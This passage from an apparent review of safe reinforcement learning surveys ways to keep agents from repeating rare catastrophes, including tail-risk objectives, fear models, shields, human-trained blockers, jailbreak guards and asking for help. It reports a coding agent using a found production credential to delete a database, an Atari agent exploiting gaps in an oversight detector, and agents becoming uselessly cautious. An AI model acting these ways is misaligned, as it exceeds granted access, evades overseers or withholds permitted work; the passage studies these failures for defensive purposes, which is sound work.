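The dangers tested were much more common than an agent deleting a database. In the driving test, the car ahead braked hard with a probability of 0.002 at each of 20 decisions, so this happened in about 4 percent of episodes, or about 16 in a batch of 400. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per episode would be absent from 96 percent of such batches. Greenberg and colleagues also tested the policy every ten steps and kept the version with the best score, so their results do not show whether agents relapsed during training.

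The sampler can help with much rarer failures if developers control the conditions that cause them. For example, a developer could build practice environments in which the agent often finds a credential with access to production. But somebody has to know that misplaced credentials are dangerous before the sampler can vary them, so the method is better suited to preventing disasters of a known kind than new ones.

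### Return capping and quantile gradients

Later methods try to learn from successful episodes without controlling the environment. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, observe that many tasks require caution only in some situations. Their agent combines an ordinary policy with a cautious one and learns how much to use each in every state. In a version of the maze, the agent relied on the cautious policy mainly near the start, where the two paths diverge. Confining caution to the states that need it would also limit overgeneralization.

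*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but counts returns above a cap C as equal to C, so the agent maximizes E[min(R, C)]. Mead, Costen and colleagues prove that this leads to the same best policy as CVaR if C is the α-quantile of that policy's returns. The proof splits the capped average into the worst fraction α of returns and the rest. The CVaR-optimal policy has the highest possible average on the worst fraction and reaches C, the maximum capped return, on the rest.

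In the database example, a cap of 0 makes the time saved by never asking worth nothing, so the risky policy earns 0 in nearly every episode and loses heavily in the rest. The careful policy earns 0 every time, so it is better. But the right cap depends on the best policy, which the agent does not yet know. Mead and colleagues estimate the cap from recent episodes and set a minimum so that the updates don't vanish.

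In the harder version of the maze, all six runs with return capping found the safe path, while none of the six with standard CVaR training reached the goal. A stronger baseline, which applied a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm to only the worst episodes, found the safe path in two runs, settled on the risky path in one and failed to reach the goal in three. The results of return capping depended heavily on the minimum cap. When it was too high, agents in the maze settled on the short path.

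Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail. They maximize

(1 − ω) · CVaR_α(R) + ω · (average of q_x(R) for x between 0 and α).

The weight ω changes how the agent learns but not its goal, because both terms are mathematically the same quantity. A network can learn quantiles step by step from all the data, as a deep Q-network learns average values, while the standard CVaR update uses only the worst episodes.

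Luo and Delage compared the methods in a maze, a simulated moon landing and a pole-balancing task, with ten runs each. In the landing task, landing on the right half of the ground added a random reward that averaged zero. Only the agents trained with quantile gradients came close to always landing on the left. Agents with return capping earned high returns in all three tasks but did not consistently avoid the risky areas. Part of the disagreement with Mead and colleagues may come from the training setup, since Luo and Delage used a different basic algorithm and only 20 episodes per update.

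Agents can also discover the risk in these tasks easily. In Luo and Delage's maze, every visit to the dangerous square gives a random reward with a standard deviation of 30, so about half of the visits end in a loss. An agent can learn to avoid that square within a few batches. None of the experiments includes an action that is disastrous only once in 10,000 times.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events are hard to learn from even when the disaster carries no unusually large penalty. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, trace the difficulty to noise from all the routine data. Let X be one example's contribution to the gradient for a single weight, and let ρ be the probability that an example is safety-critical. Assume that the contributions of routine examples average out to zero. The average of X over all the data is then the same number μ whether training keeps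 the routine examples or replaces their contributions with zero. But the variances per example differ:

Var(all examples) = E[X²] − μ²,

Var(critical examples only) = E[X² · 1_B] − μ²,

where 1_B is 1 for a critical example and 0 for a routine one. If X² is typically as large for critical examples as for others, E[X² · 1_B] equals ρ · E[X²], and it follows that

Var(critical examples only) ≤ ρ · Var(all examples).

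If one example in a million is critical, the routine data make the variance at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, as −log₁₀ ρ. The variance ratio is inversely proportional to ρ itself.

This differs from the problem Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues analyzed, where the noise came from the huge penalty for an accident. A smaller penalty could fix that problem, but the noise from routine data would remain.

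The formulas also show that filtering can greatly reduce the number of examples an agent needs. If critical examples contribute m on average, then μ = ρ · m, so the signal shrinks along with ρ. When m is about as large as a typical X, an agent that uses all the data needs roughly 1/ρ² examples before the signal is as large as the noise, while an agent that filters needs about 1/ρ. For a probability of 1 in 10,000, filtering reduces the requirement from 100 million examples to 10,000. Filtering doesn't make critical events more common, however, so those 10,000 examples would still include only about one.

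Liu and Feng's assumption that routine examples cancel out suits some tasks better than others. It would poorly describe a coding agent that is still learning to code, because routine sessions teach it a great deal. Discarding them might make the agent safer but would remove its practice at ordinary work. Liu and Feng also expect their assumption about the size of X² to hold mainly at the start of training, when a network's weights are random, but fine-tuning a language model starts from weights that already encode many skills.

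In an earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone may not be enough as critical examples, because the agent also needs near misses in which it avoided the crash. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly argues that, in crash prediction, high-risk near misses reduce the variance of the estimates without requiring more crashes. For the PocketOS failure, the useful near misses would be sessions in which an agent found a powerful access token and stopped to ask, but companies are less likely to keep records of those sessions than of deletions.

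### Training on safety-critical moments

Dense reinforcement learning applies this idea by removing uneventful steps from the training data. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes how the method starts training from critical states, deletes the uncritical states from each sequence, joins the remaining states, and passes the reward back along the shortened sequence.

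Suppose a crash happens right after step 900 of a drive, and only steps 400, 401 and 900 were critical. Ordinary temporal-difference learning would need 500 steps to carry the effect back from step 900 to step 400, but only two after the edit removes the noncritical steps. In the PocketOS session, the shortened sequence might contain the discovery of the token, the decision to use it and the deletion call.

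The best-known results, however, concern testing. According to the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the method reduced the miles needed to test a self-driving car by 99.99 percent. Researchers drove real cars on two test tracks in Michigan, surrounded by virtual traffic. They had used dense reinforcement learning to train the virtual vehicles to create dangerous situations, not to train the real cars to avoid them. The 99.99 percent figure therefore measures how much faster testers find failures, not whether a driving agent would stop crashing after training on the same situations.

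*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) trained driving policies on adversarial scenarios selected for how much the agent could learn from them. These policies crashed in 11.80 percent of test drives, compared with 18.65 percent for policies trained on replayed traffic. They also completed a larger share of the route, 79.30 percent compared with 73.69 percent, so they did not become safer by stopping early.

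Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, trained a car against an opponent that could disturb its observations only a limited number of times and learned to do so at critical moments. Because these attacks were rare in the data, the car learned from separate stores of normal and disturbed driving. This kept normal driving in the training data, which a strict filter would have removed. A constraint also kept the car's reactions to a disturbed view close to its reactions to the true one. Its collision rate under the default conditions was 3.67 percent, 46.1 percent lower than the baselines, but it still crashed in about one of every 27 episodes, far too often to count as durable avoidance.

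### Tail-risk training of language models

Chaudhary and colleagues applied CVaR and the soft risk level to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns from a reward model that predicts people's judgments. They trained GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J to continue movie reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. Training used whole batches at first, then gradually narrowed to the episodes with the worst rewards. These models scored better than models with ordinary training, especially on the most negative or toxic prompts.

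Some examples suggest that higher scores came with less coherent text. One prompt calls a movie awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continues with "was fantastic and I loved." This gets a sentiment score of 0.69, compared with −1.50 for ordinary training, but it contradicts the review. The models are small and old, and the task rewarded a change of tone, so the example is weak evidence about current systems. But it illustrates that improving the worst scores is useful only if the scores measure the actual harm.

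Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one model on many values of the risk level α so that users can adjust its caution without retraining. A small network uses α to determine how to mix several sets of added weights. This method controlled the model's caution more reliably than stating α in the prompt. In tests on models with 70 million to 8 billion weights, the adjustable model performed about as well as separate models trained for each risk level.

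An adjustable risk level could be useful for coding agents, since Ji and colleagues found that these agents barely respond to higher stakes on their own. A company could choose a strict setting for production and a looser one for staging. But this works only if the company knows in advance which sessions are dangerous. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, so it would probably have had the looser setting.

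Liu and colleagues' objective also adds no weight to a rare situation in which a model nearly always responds badly, though it helps when a model occasionally responds badly to a common request. It takes the worst fraction of the responses to each prompt, then averages the results over all prompts. Suppose the deletion has a cost of 1,000 and always happens on one prompt in 10,000, but never on any other. The CVaR cost is 1,000 for that prompt and 0.1 on average over all prompts, the same as the ordinary expected cost. Taking the worst 5 percent across all prompts and responses together would give a cost of 2.

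Both projects measured the quality and harmfulness of text rather than the effects of actions. Harmful text was also common enough in their training data to appear in ordinary batches. Their results show that tail objectives can work in language models, but not that a model trained this way would learn to avoid a deletion that appeared only once in its training data.

### Do strict limits lead to inaction?

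Critics of strict safety objectives can point to several agents that became too cautious to be useful. In one of Mead and colleagues' tests, an agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80 percent chance of winning. Standard CVaR training with α at 20 percent produced an agent that bet almost nothing. In their moon-landing test, their stronger baseline avoided the risky side but became so conservative that it stopped improving. Greenberg and colleagues' standard CVaR agents kept twice as many servers running as agents trained the ordinary way.

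The betting result is a failure of training, because betting can achieve a higher CVaR than not betting. An agent that bets one eighth of its tokens every time gains about 1.2 tokens on average in the worst fifth of its games, while an agent that never bets gains nothing. Return capping found policies that did better than doing nothing. Mead and colleagues argue that any task worth giving to a cautious agent should have such a policy, so they often set the minimum cap slightly above what doing nothing would earn. This gave the agent a reason to act in the betting game and the maze. It did not work consistently in the moon landing task, where they had to base the minimum cap on the CVaR of a policy trained for average reward. Training that policy took another 400,000 steps.

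In other cases, inaction is the best policy under the objective. Suppose that clearing out old data is worth 1 to the user and carries the 1-in-10,000 risk of a loss of 1,000. Its average value is 0.9, so an agent that maximizes average reward goes ahead. An agent that maximizes the average over the worst 5 percent of episodes refuses, because that average is 1 − 2 = −1. If the objective covered only the worst 1 percent, the task would have to be worth more than 10 for the agent to go ahead. Better training would not change these refusals, and whether they are too cautious depends on how unacceptable the loss is.

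The result changes when the agent has a safe alternative. If asking the user first removes the risk and reduces the value of the task from 1 to 0.8, the agent should ask at every risk level in the example except when it maximizes the plain average. The long path in the maze is also a safe alternative, and researchers choose test tasks partly because they have one. Luo and Delage left out two simulated robots because policies could earn high returns while wandering near the starting point, which made genuine risk-averse behavior hard to identify. A strictly trained coding agent's usefulness will therefore depend partly on the tools around it, such as a quick way to request confirmation or a deletion command that users can undo.

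## Separate danger detectors and lists of forbidden actions

Weights, penalties, replay and constraints all store the lesson from a disaster in the policy, where later training can overwrite it. Developers can instead store it in a separate component, such as a danger detector, a model that estimates whether a state or action leads to catastrophe, or a shield, which removes forbidden actions before the agent can take them. Training the policy on other tasks doesn't change either component, so a shield keeps blocking a recorded mistake even if the policy starts choosing it again. It is still difficult to recognize dangers related to the recorded ones, to avoid blocking safe actions, and to prevent the first disaster.

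### The fear model

Lipton and colleagues built a danger detector for the agents that kept walking off the hill in Adventure Seeker. Their fear model is a second neural network that estimates the probability F that a state leads to a catastrophe within a few moves. The designer only has to recognize a catastrophe after it has happened. Training then works as follows:

1. When a catastrophe occurs, the agent copies the last k states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states into a safe buffer. The number k is the fear radius.
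2. After every move, the fear model trains on a small batch. Half of the states come from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0.
3. The agent's own network trains as usual, except that its target becomes

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, Q is the network's estimate of total future reward, and the fear factor λ sets the strength of the penalty.

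The danger buffer can keep every entry because catastrophes are rare, and it supplies half of each batch used to train the fear model, so the model keeps training on old disasters. The penalty also starts several moves before the edge of the hill. The agent still visits those positions after it has learned to turn back, so it probably keeps relearning the danger without falling.

Training on equal halves exaggerates the danger, as does replay that oversamples failures. Suppose one state in 1,000 comes shortly before a catastrophe, but one in 100 does when a coding agent holds a powerful access token. A model trained on equal halves would estimate that second chance at about 91 percent instead of 1 percent.

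Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward this caution can cost. They assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the best policy is in the danger zone with a probability of at most ε. If η is the average reward per step, π* the best policy for the original task and π̃ the best policy under the fear penalty, then

η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε.

The proof starts from π*, which would incur at most λε in fear penalties, so π̃ must earn at least η(π*) − λε after penalties. Its reward before penalties cannot be lower than that, because the penalties only reduce reward.

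With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, an agent loses at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 2, which is more than the agent could earn. The assumption about ε fits a task on a hill better than work on a database, because a good coding agent regularly deletes things and so spends much of its time near the danger zone. The bound is therefore little help in predicting how cautious such an agent might become. The theorem also covers only reward, not the number of catastrophes, and requires an accurate fear model. In a second theorem, the loss from an inaccurate fear model shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. But the proof contains a constant of 3,200, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful after a single disaster.

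### Results in five games

The fear model reduced catastrophes in some games but not in all of them:

| Game | Catastrophe | Fear radius | Result compared with an ordinary deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Falling off the hill | 5 | All agents stopped falling within 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | Dropping the pole or leaving the screen | 20 | Far fewer failures |
| Seaquest | Losing a life | 5 | More reward, but about as many lost lives |
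| Asteroids | Losing a life | 5 | More reward and fewer lost lives |
| Freeway | Losing a life | 5 | Learned to score, while the ordinary agent earned nothing |

Results in Cart-Pole depended heavily on the fear radius. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of moves while others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. In the better runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, which may have helped the agent distinguish mild danger from certain failure.

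A weakness of the design is that the fear model only adds a penalty, so an agent can still accept the danger if the reward is high enough. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the Seaquest agents found policies that traded lives for points. They used a fear factor of 0.5 in all three Atari games, compared with 40 in Adventure Seeker. A larger factor might have helped, but it would also have loosened the bound on lost reward.

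### ShieldPPO

A shield leaves the agent no such choice. Shperberg and colleagues added one to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and called the result ShieldPPO. Whenever an agent makes a catastrophic mistake, ShieldPPO stores the state s and the action a as a pair in a table. The shield S(s, a) is 0 for every pair in the table and 1 for all others. The agent then acts according to

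π_S(a|s) = π(a|s) · S(s, a) / Z,

where π is the policy it has learned and Z rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose a policy deletes a volume with a probability of 0.6, asks the user with 0.3 and does nothing with 0.1. Once the deletion is in the table, the probabilities become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. If training later raised the policy's own preference for deletion to 0.999, the shielded probability would still be 0. If the table forbids every action in a state, the agent falls back on a default policy.

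Shperberg and colleagues tested the method in LavaGrid, a small grid on which an agent walks to a goal. About 94 percent of episodes contain no lava, but there are 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements of it, most of them extremely rare. Reaching the goal earns 10, and stepping into lava costs 1,000 and ends the episode. They compared ShieldPPO with four other algorithms over five runs each:

- Plain PPO mostly learned not to move, although it found the best policy in some runs.
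- Constrained policy optimization, which limits expected cost, reached a good but imperfect policy.
- PPO-Lagrangian, which uses an adjustable penalty like the multiplier λ in constrained training, ended with a negative average return.
- WCSAC, which targets the worst outcomes, almost never moved, at either of two levels of caution.

ShieldPPO was the only algorithm that reliably reached the best policy, and it never repeated a mistake. Every other algorithm repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes. WCSAC made fewer mistakes overall, but only because it stayed in place. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that plain PPO stopped moving because it kept receiving the same large penalties, while ShieldPPO received each one only once.

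A table is also easy to share. Ten agents using a common table reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with individual tables, and made fewer mistakes as a group. The group never reached the best policy without a shield. The table carried over between tasks as well. When the goal could be in any of three corners, ShieldPPO found the best policy after 30,000 steps on average, while every other method settled on not moving.

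However, LavaGrid favors an exact table. The researchers wanted each arrangement of lava to represent an unrelated danger, so the agents could not see the lava and received only a code for the current arrangement. A method that learns from similar cases therefore had no useful similarities to learn from. The agents also found out immediately which action had been catastrophic.

### Exact, learned and hybrid shields

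An exact table with correct entries never overgeneralizes, but it also never blocks a near-variant. For a coding agent, it might never block anything, because the state includes the conversation and the files, which are unlikely to be identical again. The table would have to store a simpler description, such as "production volume" and "delete". That brings back the problem of choosing a rule from one failure, since this entry would also block a user who wants to delete an unneeded production volume.

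A learned shield is a classifier trained on the recorded mistakes. It can recognize similar ones, but it can also block safe actions or let a recorded mistake through. A hybrid shield combines the two and blocks an action if either the table or the classifier flags it. Shperberg and colleagues also discuss Bloom filters, which compress a table at the price of some accidental matches. The options compare as follows, assuming correct records:

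| Shield | Blocks the recorded mistake | Blocks near-variants | Blocks safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact table | Always | Never | Never |
| Bloom filter | Always | Only by accident | Occasionally, by accident |
| Learned classifier | Usually | Often | Sometimes |
| Hybrid | Always | Often | Sometimes |

The hybrid looks best for catastrophic mistakes, because the table guarantees a minimum level of protection that does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. But Shperberg and colleagues tested only the exact table, so the last two rows of the comparison give expected rather than measured results.

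### A detector trained on human interventions

Saunders and colleagues had already tested a learned shield, the Blocker, which imitates a person's decisions about which actions to stop. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched an agent play an Atari game in slow motion and blocked every catastrophic move. They then trained a network on those decisions, and it took over the blocking. To avoid missing catastrophes, the researchers could start with a very low threshold for blocking, which causes many false alarms, and raise it until the agent could learn the game.

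In Pong, 120 labeled catastrophes were enough to train the Blocker to stop every attempt to move the paddle into the forbidden zone, and the agent still mastered the game. The Blocker worked equally well on agents with other designs, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the zone. It also stopped every catastrophe in Space Invaders, where agents were not allowed to shoot their own defensive barriers.

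Road Runner was harder because the player can die in many ways. Without oversight, agents died on the first level once every 200 frames on average. The Blocker reduced this to once every 10,000 frames but did not eliminate deaths.

An earlier version of the Blocker had failed in Road Runner, where agents can score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited in the top right corner of the screen, a position unlike those in the Blocker's training examples, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. Spending 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retraining the Blocker reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20. A detector can fail without changing, because an agent that still gains from the forbidden outcome and continues to learn is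 in effect being trained to find the detector's errors.

The approach also needs a great deal of human labor when catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe among them, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about four and a half hours. But the ratio was that low only because an untrained agent kept trying to enter the zone. After the agent had learned to avoid it, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days of continuous watching. Coding agents already avoid most disasters, so labeling their ordinary sessions would be similarly inefficient.

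### Classifiers trained on generated variants

Developers can reduce this labor by generating many training examples from a few observed failures. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried this against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a language model. Their defense was a guard, a separate classifier that reads each prompt and can block it. They started with one example of each of up to six jailbreak strategies and used another language model to write about 1,000 variants per strategy. They then trained the guard's adapter on these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.

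Known strategies then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and unseen variations on them less than 1/15 as often. Much of the improvement came from the variety of the examples. On average across both groups, about 1.3 percent of jailbreaks succeeded when the guard trained on the generated variants, compared with 12 percent when it trained on the same total number of prompts but with copies of the original examples in place of the variants. This supports the view that replaying one disaster thousands of times adds little information about related ones.

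Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to filter out the known jailbreaks. The patterns worked well against the same strategies but much less well against new variations, as one would expect of a filter closer to a list of exact matches.

The trained guard refused only slightly more harmless questions than before. But this is weak evidence about overgeneralization, because the harmless prompts used in training came from the same collection of conversations as the test questions, which were ordinary questions rather than harmless ones that resemble dangerous requests. Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid response suits low-stakes failures and may be inadequate alone when a single harmful answer can do substantial damage.

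Two later systems update guards while they are in use. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small classifier to flag unfamiliar prompts, meaning those far from the training data, and then trains an adapter on them. It needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against a new type of attack, although some types took up to 38. On the earlier data, it kept a median F1 score of 85 percent. F1 combines the share of dangerous prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

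*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a guard, used by the company Sangfor, that is deliberately trained on look-alike cases. Unlike guardrails that collect written rules, it retrains its classifier. People first confirm a new threat and provide at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 cases, half harmful and half harmless. If the threat is a new harmful topic, every harmless case concerns the same topic, so the guard cannot succeed by blocking the whole topic. For example, the cases might include both requests for help with gambling and requests for material that discourages it.

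The method reduced both kinds of error, though in different proportions:

| Threat | Harmful requests caught, before and after | Harmless requests blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% and 98.9% | 17.8% and 1.5% |
| Requests framed as role-play | 97.4% and 97.7% | 66.9% and 1.7% |

The role-play result is an example of correcting overgeneralization. The original guard blocked two thirds of harmless role-play, while the new one blocked almost none and caught slightly more of the harmful requests.

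The guard also continued to detect earlier threats after training on new ones. Each round starts from the same base model and trains on the data kept from all rounds, so the training data still covers every earlier threat. The F1 score on the first new threat was 96.7 percent after its own round and 96.2 percent five rounds later. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, usually within a day and with about two hours of human work. The exception involved a language in which the models that write the examples are weak.

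These results on lasting avoidance are stronger than those of most methods that change the policy, but they concern threats with many examples. Waiting for agents to delete thirty databases, so that a guard has examples to learn from, would do far too much damage. A guard that catches 98.9 percent of gambling requests also still misses about one in 90. Ming and colleagues tested only single requests and single exchanges, not long sessions in which an agent takes actions.

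A developer could use the same approach after a single dangerous deletion. A language model might generate examples that vary the customer, the wording and the day of the week, and pair each dangerous deletion with a safe one. Varying the day would make the guard less likely to associate danger with Fridays. The range of dangerous deletions the guard learns to recognize would then depend largely on the generating model's knowledge of databases, and a mistake in that knowledge could appear in thousands of examples.

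Even a low rate of false alarms adds up when disasters are rare. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new classifiers flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier version. Suppose a detector for coding agents had the same rates, and one command in 100,000 was catastrophic. Users would face about 50 interruptions per catastrophe at the newer rate and 380 at the older one. At a minute each, the interruptions would take less than an hour at the newer rate and more than six hours at the older one, which may be worthwhile to save a database. Users would lose much more if each alarm canceled the task instead of asking for confirmation.

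### Finding the action that caused the harm

A detector or table must forbid the right action, which can be hard to identify when harm follows a long series of steps. Saunders and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only locally avoidable catastrophes, which the agent can still prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier. Lipton and colleagues instead labeled every state within the fear radius as dangerous. That covers the decisive step if the radius is wide enough, but it also labels harmless steps as dangerous, and each wrong label can make the agent avoid something useful.

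Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent learns which action was catastrophic. In practice, they suggest, a simulator could work backward from the harm to the action that made it unavoidable, or experts could investigate, as they do after aviation accidents. Both methods become more difficult if the same action causes harm only occasionally.

For language-model agents, researchers call this task failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as finding the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. A session may contain hundreds of steps, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that tracing them by hand is expensive and prone to inconsistency. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that even the frontier models tested on Who&When, a benchmark for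 this task, were poor at locating the exact step. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's internal activity distinguished root-cause steps from others only weakly. They then trained a separate encoder to make the difference clearer.

At PocketOS, a shield on the deletion call would have saved the volume even if nobody had worked out which earlier step was the mistake. Identifying that step matters more for preventing the next incident, because an agent that still uses keys it happens to find could do other damage through calls that no shield covers.

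### The first catastrophe

A table or fear model built from an agent's own disasters cannot prevent the first one. If a group of agents shares a table, each kind of disaster still has to happen to one of them before the others can avoid it. A person who watches from the start can prevent even the first catastrophe, as in the Atari experiments, but cannot watch forever. The remaining option is for the agent to ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

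In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) analyzed when this can work. At every step, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is its overall probability of survival. An average would hide the danger, because an agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has a nearly perfect average but only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

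The agent can learn from the mentor because of an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where m(x) is the mentor's action for input x and L is a constant. If two situations are similar, using the advice for one in the other is almost as safe as asking again.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is not enough in general. If an agent asks its mentor for help in an ever smaller share of steps, catastrophe becomes nearly certain over time in some cases, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. In their proof, they divide the possible inputs into many small regions and choose the safe action in each independently, so advice about one region doesn't help with the others. There are too many regions for the agent to ask about them all.

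The result is better if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The algorithm mostly follows its current best guess about what the mentor would do. It asks for help when the current input is too far from every earlier query that led to the same action, and occasionally at random. Over T steps, with inputs described by n numbers, the added risk compared with the mentor shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both the added risk and the share of steps with a question therefore approach zero as T grows.

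They may do so very slowly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the formulas give these values for a million steps:

| Numbers describing the input | Added risk of catastrophe | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

These are upper bounds, so the algorithm may do better in practice. But describing a coding agent's situation would take far more than ten numbers, and the theorem does not guarantee that such an agent would become both safe and independent within a realistic time.

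*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn a high reward. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent cannot tell them apart, and trying one may be irreversible. They prove that, with a mentor and local generalization, an agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often, even if nobody resets the environment.

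Asking for help works only if the agent notices that a situation is unfamiliar. In Ming and colleagues' comparison with AdaptiveGuard, two of the new threats were harmful topics expressed in ordinary language. AdaptiveGuard's test for unfamiliar inputs did not flag them, so it never learned to block them. The PocketOS agent was likewise doing routine work in staging when it found the key. A detector that measured how unusual the whole session looked might not have flagged anything, but a check on where each credential came from would have given the agent a reason to ask for help.

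## Changing a model's weights after a few failures

Developers can train the agent's own network on a mistake so that the agent stops making it, whereas danger detectors and shields leave that network unchanged. A few failures are enough to start this training, but the effect of a small update may not last, and a large update changes behavior unrelated to the failure.

### Why a lesson spreads

Let a be the recorded failure, with the safe response written in, and let b be any other situation. A gradient step of size η on a changes the loss on b by about

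−η · (∇ℓ_a · ∇ℓ_b),

where the dot product measures how far the two examples pull the same weights in the same direction. If it is positive, the lesson also improves the response to b. If it is negative, the response gets worse. The overlap that carries a lesson from one customer's database to another's can therefore also carry it to a harmless deletion in staging.

Suppose a coding agent asks before the dangerous deletion 20 percent of the time and correctly carries out a safe deletion 90 percent of the time. One training step lowers the loss on the dangerous case by 0.1 and raises the loss on the safe case by 0.03. The agent now asks 22 percent of the time, so it would still usually delete the database. If every step changed the losses by the same amounts, after 16 steps the agent would ask 99 percent of the time but carry out the safe deletion only 56 percent of the time.

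### Protecting the weights that matter

*Elastic weight consolidation*, or EWC, slows down learning on the weights that earlier tasks relied on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it for a network that learns task A and then task B. While the network learns B, training minimizes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²,

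where L_B is the loss on the new task, θ*_A,ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, estimates how sharply performance on A depends on that weight. The penalty works like a set of springs that pull each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the important ones.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. After the network has seen both datasets, the log probability of a set of weights is the log probability of the new data given those weights, plus the log probability of the weights given the old data, minus a constant. The second term contains all the information the old data gives about the weights, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve around the old weights, and Fᵢ sets how narrow the curve is for weight i.

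A network with two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, shows the effect. Both start at 0. The old skills depend strongly on θ₁ (F₁ = 100) and weakly on θ₂ (F₂ = 1), so moving the weights raises the old loss by about ½(100·θ₁² + θ₂²). The new lesson is learned when the weights add up to 2, in any combination, so its loss is ½(2 − θ₁ − θ₂)².

| Training on the lesson | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Share of the lesson learned | Rise in the old loss |
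|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50.5 |
| Equal penalty of strength 2 on both weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 12.6 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.5 |
| EWC, λ = 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 99% | 1.9 |

With a low λ, the network learns nearly the whole lesson and does about a twenty-fifth of the damage, because it learns almost entirely by changing weight 2. This works only if some weights matter little to the old skills. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that large networks usually have such weights, since many different weight settings perform equally well.

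One test of EWC used handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network lost accuracy on earlier tasks as it learned new ones. An equal penalty on every weight preserved much of the old performance but kept the network from learning the new task well. With EWC, the network learned new tasks and still performed well on old ones over a long sequence. Another test used sets of ten Atari games. Each game's score was capped at 1, the human level, and the ten scores were added up. Agents with ordinary training stayed below a total of 1, while agents with EWC learned several games. The agents also had other help, including a separate replay buffer for each game, and the penalty protected a game only after 20 million frames of practice.

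A company that trains an agent on one deleted database could use EWC to protect the agent's coding skills. Protecting the lesson itself during later training is harder. Fᵢ is an average over the old data, so a single disaster barely affects it, just as in the average loss. Fᵢ also shrinks as the network becomes more certain. In a simple yes-or-no model, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the safe answer. That product is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.001 when p is 0.999. EWC then barely penalizes changes to the relevant weights, though a large enough change would bring the mistake back. A developer could calculate F separately for the disaster and give it its own large λ, much like a severity weight in the loss.

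### Rehearsal

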